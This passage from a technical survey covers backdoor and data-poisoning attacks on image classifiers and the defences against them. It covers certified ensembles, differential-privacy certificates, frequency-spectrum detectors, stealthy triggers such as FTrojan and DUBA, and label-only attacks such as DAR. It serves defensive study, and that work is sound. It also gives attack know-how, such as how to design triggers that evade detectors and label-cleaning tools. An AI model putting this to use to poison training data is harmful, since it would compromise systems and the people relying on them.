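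The proof assumes that one altered image gives the attacker full control of the model trained on the part containing it. It also assumes that the attacker can put every poisoned image in a different part, so that a limited number of them affects as many models as possible. Both assumptions are pessimistic. One poisoned image among 200 will rarely install a working backdoor, so these ensembles probably resist more poison than their certificates cover.

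The guarantee holds even though the defender counts the votes after any poisoning. If an attacker added at most 45 images, removing them would change at most 45 votes, so an ensemble trained without them would have given the same answer. The defender can conclude this without knowing which images the attacker added, or whether there was an attacker.

### What the guarantee promises for a triggered image

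Suppose that an attacker has poisoned a road-sign dataset and then sticks a yellow note on a stop sign. Let $S$ be the original dataset, $S'$ the poisoned one and $T(x)$ the picture of the sign with the note. If the vote on this picture is decisive enough for a certificate, then

$$f_{S'}(T(x)) = f_S(T(x))$$

The poisoned classifier gives the picture the same label as an unpoisoned classifier would, but that label may not be "stop". The note may cover some of the lettering or happen to act as a natural backdoor, and an unpoisoned classifier would then make the same mistake. The certificate removes the attacker's influence through the training data but leaves every weakness the classifier would have had anyway.

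A certificate for the sign without the note doesn't apply to the sign with it, because the models may vote differently on the two pictures. If the note alone narrows the winning label's lead among the unpoisoned models, a few poisoned images may be enough to change the result. Certified accuracy measured on ordinary test images can therefore overstate how often a certificate will be available during an attack. The defender can still see the votes on each picture as it arrives and refuse to answer when the lead is too small.

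To rule out the attacker's success altogether, the guarantee has to cover the change to the test image as well. A joint certificate has a budget of $k$ training examples and a limit $\rho$ on the size of the trigger:

$$f_{S'}(x') = f_S(x) \quad \text{for every } S' \text{ within } k \text{ changes of } S \text{ and every } x' \text{ within } \rho \text{ of } x$$

The right-hand side now contains the original picture. If an unpoisoned classifier labels the stop sign correctly without a trigger, the poisoned classifier also labels it correctly with any small enough trigger added. For that picture, the certificate rules out both natural and planted triggers of that size. This is close to requiring that no trigger works, except that the family of triggers is precisely defined and their failure is proved rather than checked by search.

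### Random bags of training images

Fixed parts are not the only way to limit how many models see the poison. In bagging, each model trains on a random sample, or bag, of $k$ images, drawn with replacement from all $n$. If the attacker has altered $m$ of the $n$ images, the chance that a bag contains at least one of them is

$$p = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) derived the certificate for this method, and Rose and Oprea obtain it as a special case of their own. Suppose an attacker has altered 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and each bag holds 1,000. About 61% of bags then contain no altered images, because $0.9995^{1000} \approx 0.61$, and $p$ is about 0.39. In the worst case, every model trained on a poisoned bag switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. This lowers the winner's share by 0.39 and raises the runner-up's by the same amount, so the winner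 needs a lead of more than $2p$, about 0.79. A vote of 90% to 10% would be enough, but 85% to 15% would not.

The quantity $p$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of bags drawn from the original and altered data. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Altering the data therefore can't change a class's expected share of the votes by more than $p$, whatever rule turns bags into votes.

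No lead can exceed 1, so $p$ must stay below one half. With bags of 1,000, even a unanimous vote can protect against at most 34 altered images, or 0.07% of the dataset. Bags of 100 would raise the limit to 345 images, but each model would then have about ten images per class to learn from, and the models would seldom agree.

The true vote shares are defined over infinitely many models, so the defender has to estimate them from a finite number. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They set the error limits so that the chance of any false certificate in the whole test set is at most 0.1%. With these limits, even if all 1,000 CIFAR-10 models agree on an image, the defender can rely on a true vote share of only about 98%, which lowers the ceiling from 34 images to 32.

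### Adding noise to cover the trigger

Bagging alone can't give a joint certificate, because every model classifies the triggered test image and the trigger might change all of their predictions. Rose and Oprea therefore add random noise to the test image and to the training images in each bag. They also assume the attacker changes each poisoned image by at most $\varepsilon_f$ and the test image by at most $\varepsilon_{te}$, measured as Euclidean distances with pixel values between 0 and 1.

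Noise blurs the difference between an altered image and its original. A poisoned bag no longer has to count as completely lost, because the noisy version of it may look much like a noisy version of the clean bag. If a bag contains $s$ poisoned images and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the total variation distance is at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2}\right) - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon_f^2 + \varepsilon_{te}^2}}{\sigma}$$

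where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. The defender averages this over the number of poisoned images that a random bag might contain.

Rose and Oprea's backdoor experiments on CIFAR-10 used bags of 1,000, changes of at most 0.5 and noise of 0.5 or 0.75. With 25 poisoned images and noise of 0.5, the formula gives these requirements:

| What the attacker may change | Noise | Lead required |
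|---|---|---|
| Training images, without limit | None | 0.79 |
| Training images, by at most 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Training images and the test image, by at most 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.89 |

A bag with one poisoned image counts as 0.38 of a loss in the middle row and as a full loss in the top row. Adding the trigger raises the required lead above that of plain bagging, because the trigger reaches every model, including the 61% trained without poisoned images. Rose and Oprea's full method uses more than total variation to compare the two random procedures, so it can certify some images with a smaller lead than the table gives.

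The noise also damages the pictures. Its standard deviation is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a mid-grey pixel has about a one-in-three chance of moving beyond pure black or pure white. This makes the models less accurate and less likely to agree, so the required lead may be harder to reach even though it is smaller.

### How the noisy bags perform

Rose and Oprea compare their method with *RAB* (2020), an earlier certificate that adds noise to the training images but uses the whole dataset every time. RAB can't discard any poison, so if $m$ images each change by $\varepsilon_f$, the dataset changes by $\varepsilon_f\sqrt{m}$, and the noise has to grow to match.

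One comparison of Rose and Oprea's method with RAB used MNIST-17, which contains only the digits 1 and 7. The attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by at most 1, equivalent to turning one black pixel white, and couldn't change labels. Poisoning 2% of the 13,007 training images, or about 260, moves the dataset by about 16 units, while the noise was 0.75 or 1. A bag of 100 images contains two poisoned ones on average and moves by about 1.4. At this poisoning rate, Rose and Oprea's method certified more than 45% of test images as correct, and RAB certified none.

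That is a clear improvement on RAB, but MNIST-17 is a very easy task with only two answers. A program that ignored its training data and always answered "1" would be right about half the time, however much of the data was poisoned. At this poisoning rate, a certified accuracy of 45% is therefore evidence that the mathematics works, but only weak evidence that the classifier would be useful.

CIFAR-10 is harder. In Rose and Oprea's comparison, with changes of at most 0.5, RAB in one of its noise settings certified 18.4% of test images at the lowest poisoning rate, compared with the 10% that random guessing would get right. It certified none at higher rates.

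*RAB* reports much higher figures for MNIST in its own tests. With a one-pixel trigger, certified accuracy was 99.7% at a robustness radius of 0.2 and 72.6% at a radius of 2. The guarantee limits the size of the changes rather than the number of altered images, so these radii aren't poisoning rates.

Rose and Oprea found that noise helps only against small changes to the images. On MNIST, when the attacker could make only changes of size 1, adding noise let them certify against considerably more poisoned images than bagging alone. At size 2, the advantage almost disappeared. When the attacker can alter images freely, the defender does better to leave out the noise, which keeps the models accurate, and rely on most bags being clean.

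Randomly changing labels, which protects against dirty-label attacks, reduced accuracy even more and beat plain bagging only on the two-class tasks. In a ten-class task, a wrong label removes the only information a model has about what the picture shows. On the two-class task MNIST-17, combining strong label noise with strong image noise gave certificates that covered changes to up to 3.5% of the training set when the test image contained no trigger.

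BagFlip, by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), combines bags with a different kind of noise, which randomly replaces pixel values. Its guarantee covers attacks that change a limited number of values, by any amount. That suits a patch, which alters a few pixels completely. Rose and Oprea's method reproduces BagFlip's certificates exactly. It can also handle dirty-label attacks on ordinary multi-class problems, which BagFlip can do only if the number of classes equals the number of values a pixel can take.

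None of the joint certificates described so far would cover the 3×3 white square from the discussion of CBD, because its size, about 2.6, is five times the CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5. Within that limit, a 3×3 patch could change each colour value by about a tenth of its range, and a pattern over the whole image could change each value by about two steps out of 255.

### Certificates from differential privacy

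Differential privacy began as a way to publish statistics about sensitive records without revealing much about any one person. A random procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one record and every set of outcomes $B$,

$$\Pr[M(X) \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X') \in B] + \delta$$

If $M$ trains a classifier and $B$ is the outcome that the classifier labels a certain picture "ship", this limits how much one poisoned image can change the probability of that label. An outsider can't learn much about a record that has little influence, and for the same reason an attacker can't do much with it.

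The standard private training method, DP-SGD, limits each image's influence at every training step. It picks a random batch of images, computes the change each image would make to the weights, shortens any change above a fixed length, and adds noise to the total. Each model trained this way can learn from the whole dataset, unlike the individual models in DPA and bagging.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a joint certificate. It keeps the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$, which avoids the information loss in the summaries that earlier work usually used. It then combines the resulting curve for training with another for noise added to the test image.

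Their settings allow a rough estimate of the budget. On CIFAR-10, they trained for eight passes through the data, or about 3,125 steps. Each batch contained about 128 of the 50,000 images, and the noise was three times the length limit. They report that a step then behaves much like plain bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of $3 / (128/50{,}000) \approx 1{,}170$, relative to the influence of one image. Over all the steps, $m$ added or removed images shift the outcome by

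$$\frac{m\sqrt{3125}}{1170} \approx 0.048\,m \text{ standard deviations}$$

A vote of 90% to 10% can withstand a shift of 1.28, or about 27 poisoned images. The bagging example needed nearly the same vote to cover 25. Training for twice as long would reduce the 27 to about 19, because each additional step gives the attacker another opportunity.

Saxena and colleagues also combine DPA with noise at test time. If the attacker alters $R$ of $N$ parts and the noisy test image has a total variation distance of $\delta_b$ from its noisy original, the distance for the whole procedure is

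$$\frac{R}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_b$$

If an attacker alters ten of the 100 parts and leaves the test image untouched, the winner needs a lead of 0.2. A trigger half as large as the noise's standard deviation has $\delta_b \approx 0.20$, which brings the total distance to 0.28, so a lead of 0.56 is enough. The defender trains the 100 models once and uses them for every test image.

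Saxena and colleagues found that an earlier certificate based on differential privacy, by Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), did not account for the greater influence of several poisoned images acting together. They had to correct its calculation before comparing it with their own. A buyer can trust a certificate only if its proof is correct, and ordinary testing won't reveal a mistake in the proof.

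The networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, which makes learning from few images much easier. But the certificate covers only changes to CIFAR-10 or MNIST, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who had poisoned the ImageNet data.

### Bounding the training steps themselves

All these methods change how the defender trains, and most of them need many models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead takes one model and a given training procedure, and calculates every set of weights an attacker could have caused the model to reach.

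As a simplified example, suppose a model has a single weight, and each training step moves it by the step size times the average of 100 numbers between −1 and 1, one from each image. An attacker who controls one of the images can change that average by at most $2/100 = 0.02$. If the step size is 0.1, the weight after the first step is within 0.002 of the value it would have had without poisoning.

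At the second step, the pushes from the clean images depend on the weight, which is now known only as a range. The calculation must therefore find the largest and smallest pushes that any weight in that range could produce, then add the attacker's direct influence. The range usually widens with each step. At the end of training, the defender has a range for every weight in the network. If all the networks within those ranges give a test image the same label, that prediction has a certificate.

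Sosnin and colleagues cover attackers who make limited changes to images and attackers who insert anything they like. They assume the attacker knows the network's structure and starting weights, the data, and the training settings, so the guarantee does not depend on keeping the training procedure secret.

The calculated ranges are wider than they need to be because treating each weight separately admits combinations that no poisoned dataset could produce. This excess carries over into the next step. If the ranges grow too wide, they include networks that predict different labels even when no real attack could change the label, and the defender gets no certificate. Sosnin and colleagues also use mixed-integer programming, a form of exact optimisation, to get tighter ranges. They suggest combining their approach with voting methods, since the two limit the attacker in different ways.

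### Small budgets, lost accuracy and many models

The published budgets are small compared with what attacks need. With bags of 1,000, a CIFAR-10 certificate can cover at most 34 altered images, while researchers have planted working backdoors in ordinary CIFAR-10 models with 50 to 75. Such a certificate is of limited use against these attacks, although a defender may have reason to think that a real attacker could alter fewer images than it covers.

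Defenders of the approach can reply that a certificate gives only a lower limit on robustness. If 75 images are poisoned, a bag of 1,000 contains one or two of them on average. The proof treats every model trained on a poisoned image as compromised, but one or two examples will seldom teach a network a trigger. An ensemble may therefore defeat the 75-image attack even though no certificate covers it. That expectation is sensible, but like any other experimental defence, it still has to be tested against an adaptive attacker.

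Accuracy is a more basic problem, because a model trained on a fiftieth of the data learns less than one trained on all of it, especially about rare features. If the dog breed from the previous section has 200 photographs in a collection of 50,000, it would appear about four times in a bag of 1,000. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge the loss of accuracy and hope that better training will reduce it.

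The computation is easier to reduce. Rose and Oprea trained thousands of networks, but these were small, used small samples, and many could run in parallel. Every prediction still requires running every network, which matters more for a camera in a car than for a system that sorts photographs overnight. DPA with 100 parts needs much less computation, and Abstract Gradient Training doesn't use an ensemble.

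Scale is harder to deal with. Rose and Oprea, and Saxena and colleagues, tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose pictures are at most 32 pixels wide. The usual ImageNet training set has about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes. Splitting it into 1,000 parts would leave each model with one or two pictures per class. A defender could start from a network that already recognises most objects, but would then have to trust the data used to train that network.

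Rose and Oprea also suggest that a proof using the actual behaviour of neural networks on photographs might certify larger budgets with the same models. Their proofs use only the vote shares and allow for any learning method, including absurd ones that change their answer completely because of one image.

### How much poison any defence could tolerate

Better proofs may not help indefinitely. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a limit that they call the Lethal Dose Conjecture. Suppose that even the most efficient learning method needs about $n$ clean examples to predict accurately. Then, with a training set of $N$ examples, no defence can guarantee accuracy against more than roughly

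$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. They proved this for several simple kinds of learning problem, but not in general.

Rare features show why the limit is plausible. Suppose the only evidence for some rule appears in one example out of every $n$. A learner needs about $n$ examples to see it once, and a dataset of $N$ examples contains about $N/n$ of them. An attacker who can alter that many can erase or contradict all of the evidence, and no later processing can recover it.

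DPA comes close to this limit if it uses the most efficient learner. The defender divides the data into $N/n$ parts of $n$ examples each, just enough to train an accurate model on each part. If nearly all the models agree, the vote tolerates a number of altered examples equal to about half the number of parts. For CIFAR-10 with $n = 1{,}000$, there are 50 parts, so the vote tolerates about 25 altered examples. The ceiling for bags of the same size was 34. If the conjecture is right, a better voting scheme can improve these numbers by at most a constant factor, and larger gains have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

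The conjecture also implies that the tolerable poisoning rate is about $1/n$, however large the dataset. A defender who collects ten times as many images can therefore tolerate ten times as many poisoned ones. This helps against an attacker who can place a fixed number of images, but not against one who controls a fixed share of the source.

HARVEY, from the section on detectors, worked at a poisoning rate of 10%, far above any such limit. But the poison in its tests was easy to learn, whereas the conjecture is about guarantees against every possible attack. A defender might therefore want to filter out the obvious poison first and use a certificate for the rest.

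The proof for DPA fails if the defender first filters the whole dataset, because one altered image may change which other images the filter removes and so affect many parts at once. The defender can keep the guarantee by running a separate filter inside each part, since DPA allows any training procedure there. But a part with 200 images may contain only one poisoned example, which would give most detectors very little evidence.

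## Whether poisoned images can be recognised from their pixels or their frequency spectrum

A filter that judges each image separately, by a rule set in advance, would avoid the problem of filtering before a certificate, because one altered image couldn't change what the filter does with the others. It could also catch a poisoned image that was the only one in its part of the data, and the defender wouldn't have to train a network on the suspect data first. But such a filter works only if poisoning leaves something recognisable in the image itself.

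In 2021, a detector that examined frequency spectra caught 98.5% of the poisoned images in its tests. Later attacks leave fainter traces in the spectrum or put them where the detector is less likely to pick them up, and some do not alter any training images.

### A picture as a sum of waves

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. For one colour channel of an $N \times N$ image with pixel values $x(m,n)$ between 0 and 255, the transform gives each pattern a strength, or coefficient:

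$$X(j,k) = c_j c_k \sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\,\cos\frac{\pi(2m+1)j}{2N}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2N}$$

Here $c_0 = \sqrt{1/N}$, and every other $c_j$ is $\sqrt{2/N}$. The indices $j$ and $k$ determine how quickly the pattern changes down and across the image. $X(0,0)$ depends only on the average brightness, and $X(0,1)$ measures a slow change from left to right. In a 32×32 image, $X(31,31)$ measures a pattern that changes sign at every pixel, like a fine chessboard. The image has 1,024 pixels and 1,024 coefficients, and the inverse transform rebuilds it exactly from those coefficients.

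Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, because sky, fur and road surfaces change gradually and sharp edges cover little of the picture. Low frequencies therefore account for most of a natural image. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) cites older studies in which the spectrum falls on average roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the frequency along one axis. If this curve describes energy, the square of a coefficient, then the typical size of a coefficient shrinks as $1/f$. If that size were 600 at frequency 1, it would be 20 at frequency 30.

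Suppose an attacker adds 30 to one coefficient. At frequency 1, this change is a twentieth of the coefficient's usual size, well within the normal variation between photographs. At frequency 30, it is one and a half times the usual size, so it is much easier to detect.

A person would see almost nothing in either case. The transform preserves the sum of squares, so the squared changes to all 1,024 pixels add up to $30^2 = 900$. The average change, as a root mean square, is

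$$\sqrt{\frac{900}{1024}} \approx 0.94$$

levels out of 255, and no pixel moves by more than two levels.

A small patch spreads its change across the frequency spectrum. Changing a single pixel by 30 levels spreads the change over all 1,024 coefficients. A 3×3 white square on a mid-grey background changes nine pixels by about 128 levels each, which alters the coefficients by an average of 12. Most high-frequency coefficients are small enough for this to be a large change, so a patch that covers less than 1% of the picture can affect a large part of its spectrum.

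### Similarity scores and human inspection

Papers on hidden triggers usually support their claims of invisibility by comparing each poisoned image with its original. The most common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), based on the mean squared change to the pixel values (MSE):

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means a smaller change to the image. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) reports a PSNR of 40.9 decibels on CIFAR-10 for its attack, FTrojan, which corresponds to an average change of 2.3 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. Another score, SSIM, compares the brightness and contrast of small regions and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares a neural network's representations of the two images.

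Image-similarity scores such as SSIM are a poor guide to what people notice. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an SSIM of 0.991 on ImageNet for the BadNets square and only 0.976 for its own attack, DUBA. Yet it calls BadNets the least stealthy attack in the comparison because anyone can see the square. BadNets scores well because SSIM averages over the whole image, and the square leaves almost all of it unchanged.

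Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, use PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS scores as their measures of "human inspection". Wang and colleagues likewise argue from scores and sample pictures. Neither approach measures how often a person would pick out a poisoned image, and the scores require the original image, which an inspector doesn't have.

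A proper test would show people a mixture of clean and poisoned images without the originals, tell them what kind of trigger to look for, and compare their accuracy with chance. For dirty-label attacks, it should also show the labels, since a visibly wrong label is reason enough to remove an image.

### A detector trained on simulated tampering

Zeng and colleagues examined eight triggers from the literature, including white squares, watermarks, a Hello Kitty picture blended over the image, faint noise and artificially generated facial features. All eight produced unusually strong high frequencies. Patches produced them for the reason given above. Blending two unrelated pictures increases the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the networks that generated the facial features leave fine artefacts when they enlarge an image.

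The detector learns from clean images and tampered copies of them. The defender makes the copies by adding random white blocks, coloured blocks, noise, shadows or faint traces of another picture, then trains a network to distinguish the two groups by their DCT coefficients. The defender doesn't need to see any real poison or the model under attack. Across three datasets, the detector caught an average of 98.5% of poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues also trained detectors on the pixels themselves, and these did much worse on CIFAR-10:

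| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Caught from the spectrum | Caught from the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets square | 90.5% | 1.4% |
| Patterned square | 99.8% | 12.6% |
| Picture of a real object | 99.6% | 10.2% |
| Blended picture | 96.3% | 30.9% |
| Watermark | 99.99% | 72.2% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 99.99% | 56.5% |
| Change to a few pixels | 100% | 0% |

The detector was not trained on these exact triggers, but some of its training examples were close to them. A random white block resembles the BadNets square, and a faint second picture resembles the blended trigger. The results therefore show only that the detector generalises within familiar kinds of tampering, not that it requires no prior knowledge of the attack, as Zeng and colleagues claim.

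The detector's false alarm rate can also be calculated from its accuracy. When half of the test images were clean and half had BadNets squares, the detector classified 94.1% of all images correctly. It caught 90.5% of the poisoned images, so it must have wrongly flagged 2.3% of the clean ones.

In a real dataset, poisoned images are much rarer. Suppose that 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images have BadNets squares:

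$$\text{poison missed: } 500 \times 0.095 \approx 48 \qquad \text{clean images discarded: } 49{,}500 \times 0.023 \approx 1{,}140$$

Only 28% of the flagged images are poisoned, but losing the 1,140 clean ones does the defender little harm. The filter misses 48 poisoned images, fewer than the 75 that other researchers used to reproduce BadNets on CIFAR-10, so it might well stop this attack.

Deciding whether the dataset contains any poison is harder. The detector would flag about 1,590 images in the poisoned dataset and 1,150 in a clean one. The clean count would vary randomly by only about 34 either way, so a defender who knew the exact false alarm rate could tell the two datasets apart. If the attacker had poisoned only 50 images, the detector would flag about 1,194, which is too close to 1,150 for a reliable conclusion.

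The false alarm rate also depends heavily on the type of picture. Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to photographs of German traffic signs. It still caught 99.6% of the BadNets images, but its accuracy implies that it also flagged about 63% of the clean ones. After further training with 100 clean traffic-sign images, false alarms fell to about 17%, but detection of blended triggers fell from 96% to 46%. Even a detector trained on the full set of traffic signs flagged about 12% of the clean images. A defender whose images come from many sources would probably have to measure the false alarm rate separately for each, using images known to be clean.

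### Smooth triggers

Zeng and colleagues then looked for triggers without high-frequency traces. Blurred versions of existing triggers succeeded on only 75.5% of images on average and lowered clean accuracy from 85.5% to 76.3%. Searching for a smooth pattern that already pushed an ordinary network towards one class worked better. This is close to using a natural backdoor as the planted trigger. With this pattern on 10% of the training images, the attack succeeded 97.25% of the time and clean accuracy was 84.5%. The average spectrum of the triggered images resembled that of natural photographs.

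Despite that resemblance, the detector classified 82.5% of images correctly after a little more training on images with the smooth trigger. It also detected an average of 89% of images with other blurred triggers it had not seen. Rejecting the images it flagged at test time reduced the smooth trigger's success rate to 19.7%.

A detector trained on an ordinary blurred trigger instead was much less useful, because it learned to recognise only that trigger. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the optimised trigger works better because it is harder to distinguish from clean images, so a detector that learns to catch it also catches less subtle triggers.

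However, the improved detector raises more false alarms. An attack success rate of 19.7% means that it missed about 20% of the triggered images that would have fooled the classifier. If half the test images were clean, as in the earlier experiments, an overall accuracy of 82.5% implies that it wrongly flagged about 15% of the clean ones. At these rates, a defender with a dataset of 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, would discard about 7,400 clean images and keep about 100 poisoned ones.

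### Triggers hidden in the spectrum

Early hidden triggers were designed to be invisible in the pixels. FTrojan spreads a faint, fixed pattern over the whole image, mainly in its colours, to which people are less sensitive than to brightness. Wang and colleagues report success rates above 99% on five datasets, with clean accuracy at most 1.1 points below that of an unpoisoned model. On CIFAR-10, STRIP, the consistency test from the section on detectors, missed 77% of the triggered images while wrongly rejecting 11% of the clean ones. STRIP lays other pictures over the image under test, and Wang and colleagues think this disturbs the spectrum enough to disable the trigger.

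Three general-purpose outlier detectors, applied to the images' frequency spectra, did hardly better than random choice at finding the poison. Only 5 to 6% of the images they ranked as most unusual were poisoned, compared with 5% of the whole dataset.

This is weak evidence that FTrojan is hidden in the spectrum, because photographs differ from one another in many ways that have nothing to do with poisoning. A general outlier detector has no reason to prefer FTrojan's small change over an unusual texture or a blurry background. A test designed for fixed patterns should do better. High-frequency coefficients in photographs are positive about as often as negative, so their average over a large collection should be close to zero. Suppose that one of them varies with a standard deviation of 10 and the attacker adds 30 to it in 1% of 50,000 images. The average then shifts by 0.3, while its random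 variation is only

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{50{,}000}} \approx 0.045$$

A shift nearly seven times this size would stand out even among thousands of coefficients. In Qiao and colleagues' plots, the average spectrum of FTrojan images does have two clear spikes. An adaptive attacker would avoid adding the same pattern to every image.

FIBA, an attack first developed for medical images, moves the trace to the low frequencies by mixing part of another picture's spectrum into the image. Qiao and colleagues found that this causes a noticeable colour shift in the average spectrum. When Gao and colleagues reran the attack on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.3% of images, but it succeeded on only 68.8% when Qiao and colleagues reran it, so comparisons between attacks from different papers are rough at best.

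Gao and colleagues designed DUBA to be hard to see in both the pixels and the spectrum. It succeeded on 98.96% to 99.98% of images across four datasets and three kinds of network. They tested it against Zeng and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10 and reported these detection rates:

| Attack | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Blended picture | 96.4% |
| BadNets | 91.7% |
| WaNet | 69.0% |
| FIBA | 58.2% |
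| DUBA | 49.96% |

The table probably gives the share of poisoned images that the detector flagged, because its figures for BadNets and the blended picture almost match the shares that Zeng and colleagues caught, 90.5% and 96.3%. On that reading, the detector flagged about half of the DUBA images. If it also flagged only 2.3% of the clean ones, it did far better than guessing. Gao and colleagues conclude that DUBA evades the detector because its detection rate is below 50%, which would be right if the table gave the detector's accuracy on a half-clean test set, where guessing scores 50%.

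Detecting half of the poisoned images is rarely enough. If the attacker had poisoned 500 training images, 250 would remain. If the detector were used to filter incoming images, it would still let through half of the attacker's attempts. DUBA also uses a fainter trigger during training than at test time, so the poisoned training images may be harder to recognise than the images the attacker later submits.

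Qiao and colleagues' attack makes small changes to the low frequencies, where natural images already vary most. It succeeded on at least 99.7% of images in each of the five datasets tested. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned images have a PSNR of 44.3 decibels, which corresponds to an average change of about 1.6 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. They call frequency inspection ineffective against the attack because the average spectra of 10,000 clean and 10,000 poisoned images look alike when plotted.

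Qiao and colleagues' plot of average spectra lacks the obvious spikes and stripes of earlier attacks, but they give no detection rate, so their result doesn't show that a trained detector would miss their attack. Zeng and colleagues' smooth triggers also produced natural-looking average spectra, and a detector trained on examples still caught most of them. Averaging hides differences that appear only in combinations of coefficients, and the largest coefficients can dominate the colours of the plot.

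### Poisoning that alters no training image

An attacker who changes only labels gives the target label to training images that already share some feature, such as a particular background colour. At test time, the attacker adds that feature to any image they want the classifier to get wrong.

The drawback is that some ordinary test images also have the feature. If 5% of the training images have it and receive the attacker's label, about 5% of the test images will have it too, and the classifier will misclassify most of them. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, an earlier method that relabelled 10% of the images succeeded on only 50.9% of triggered images and lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points, averaged over six datasets.

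The paper's own attack searches for a feature that networks learn easily enough to need far fewer false labels. With 0.5% of the images relabelled, it succeeded on 92.1% of triggered images on average and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. With 0.1% relabelled, it succeeded 98.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 45.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. An attacker who could see only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set still achieved a 90.3% success rate.

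The DAR attack in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds ImageNet images whose low frequencies are already alike and relabels them. At test time, the attacker triggers the backdoor by giving other images the same low frequencies. With 1% of the images relabelled, the attack succeeded 99.68% of the time, and clean accuracy was 69.77%, compared with 69.76% without an attack.

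The unchanged accuracy is surprising, because it should have fallen by about 0.7 points if the network applied the rule to the 1% of clean test images that fit it. Differences in training may have hidden a small loss. A network poisoned at the same rate by another version of the attack, which uses a small patch of the image as the feature, was slightly more accurate than the unpoisoned network. When Lee and colleagues relabelled 3% of the images by frequency pattern, accuracy did fall, by 1.6 points in one network and 2.1 in another.

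The DAR backdoor also survived distillation, in which a second network is trained to reproduce the outputs of the first. The second network was trained only on clean images. With 3% of the images relabelled, the DAR backdoor still succeeded on more than 96% of images. Many clean images fit its rule, so the second network could learn the rule from the first network's outputs. The success rate of a BadNets backdoor fell from 99% to about 0.1%, because none of the clean images contained its trigger square and the second network therefore had no examples of how the first responded to it.

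This attacker controls all of the first network's training, not just part of its data, so the result applies mainly to people who reuse someone else's model. They could inspect every image in their own training set and find nothing, because nobody has altered any. But the backdoor depends on which clean images the second network is trained on. When Lee and colleagues removed the attacker's target class from those images, the attack's success rate fell to zero.

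The same dependence may reveal the attack. If the first network gives the attacker's label to about 3% of clean images, it will put roughly 1,500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into a class that should contain 50. A buyer who counted the predictions for each class would notice this. The count would be much less useful against the attack on CIFAR-10, where giving the attacker's label to 0.5% of the 10,000 test images would add only 50 to a class of 1,000.

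### Whether defenders could check labels instead

Checking the labels can still expose an attack that alters no image. DAR is an extreme case. Relabelling 1% of ImageNet moves about 13,000 images into a class of about 1,300. The class grows to eleven times its normal size, and more than nine in ten of its images are mislabelled. A reviewer who looked at ten images from the class would almost certainly notice.

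Smaller attacks can hide among ordinary mistakes. Suppose that honest annotators mislabel 1% of CIFAR-10, or about 50 images in each class, and that a reviewer checks 200 random images per class:

| False labels added to one class | Errors expected among 200 images |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 50 (0.1% of the dataset) | 4 |
| 250 (0.5% of the dataset) | 11 |

Eleven errors in one class and about two in each of the others would be clear evidence of a problem, but four errors in one class would not. If honest annotators mislabelled 5% of the images, the counts would be about 10 in each of the other classes, 12 in the class targeted by the smaller attack and 19 in the class targeted by the larger one. The smaller attack would then be almost impossible to detect from a sample, and the larger one would be harder to detect.

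Checking every label works better than sampling. A second annotator who makes independent mistakes on 1% of images would disagree with nearly all 50 false labels, and with about 1,000 others because of honest mistakes. Removing every disputed image would discard about 2% of the data and leave perhaps one poisoned image. This doubles the cost of labelling, which is modest for 50,000 small pictures of common objects but high for millions of images or for medical scans that only specialists can read. It also fails if the attacker controls both annotators.

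Software cannot replace the second annotator if it learns from the suspect data. CleanLab, a widely used tool for finding label errors, flags images on which a trained model has little confidence in the given label. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* found that CleanLab failed because the model had learned the attacker's rule and so was confident in the false labels. The attack also had success rates of 78% to 100% against five training methods designed to tolerate label errors. These methods assume that errors are random, but the attacker's errors follow a rule that is easy to learn.

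MSPC, a 2024 consistency test based on the network's behaviour, did better. It scales the pixel values as SCALE-UP does, and it reduced the attack's success on CIFAR-10 to 23.9%. STRIP reduced DAR's success to 38.4% on one network but left it at 95.8% on another.

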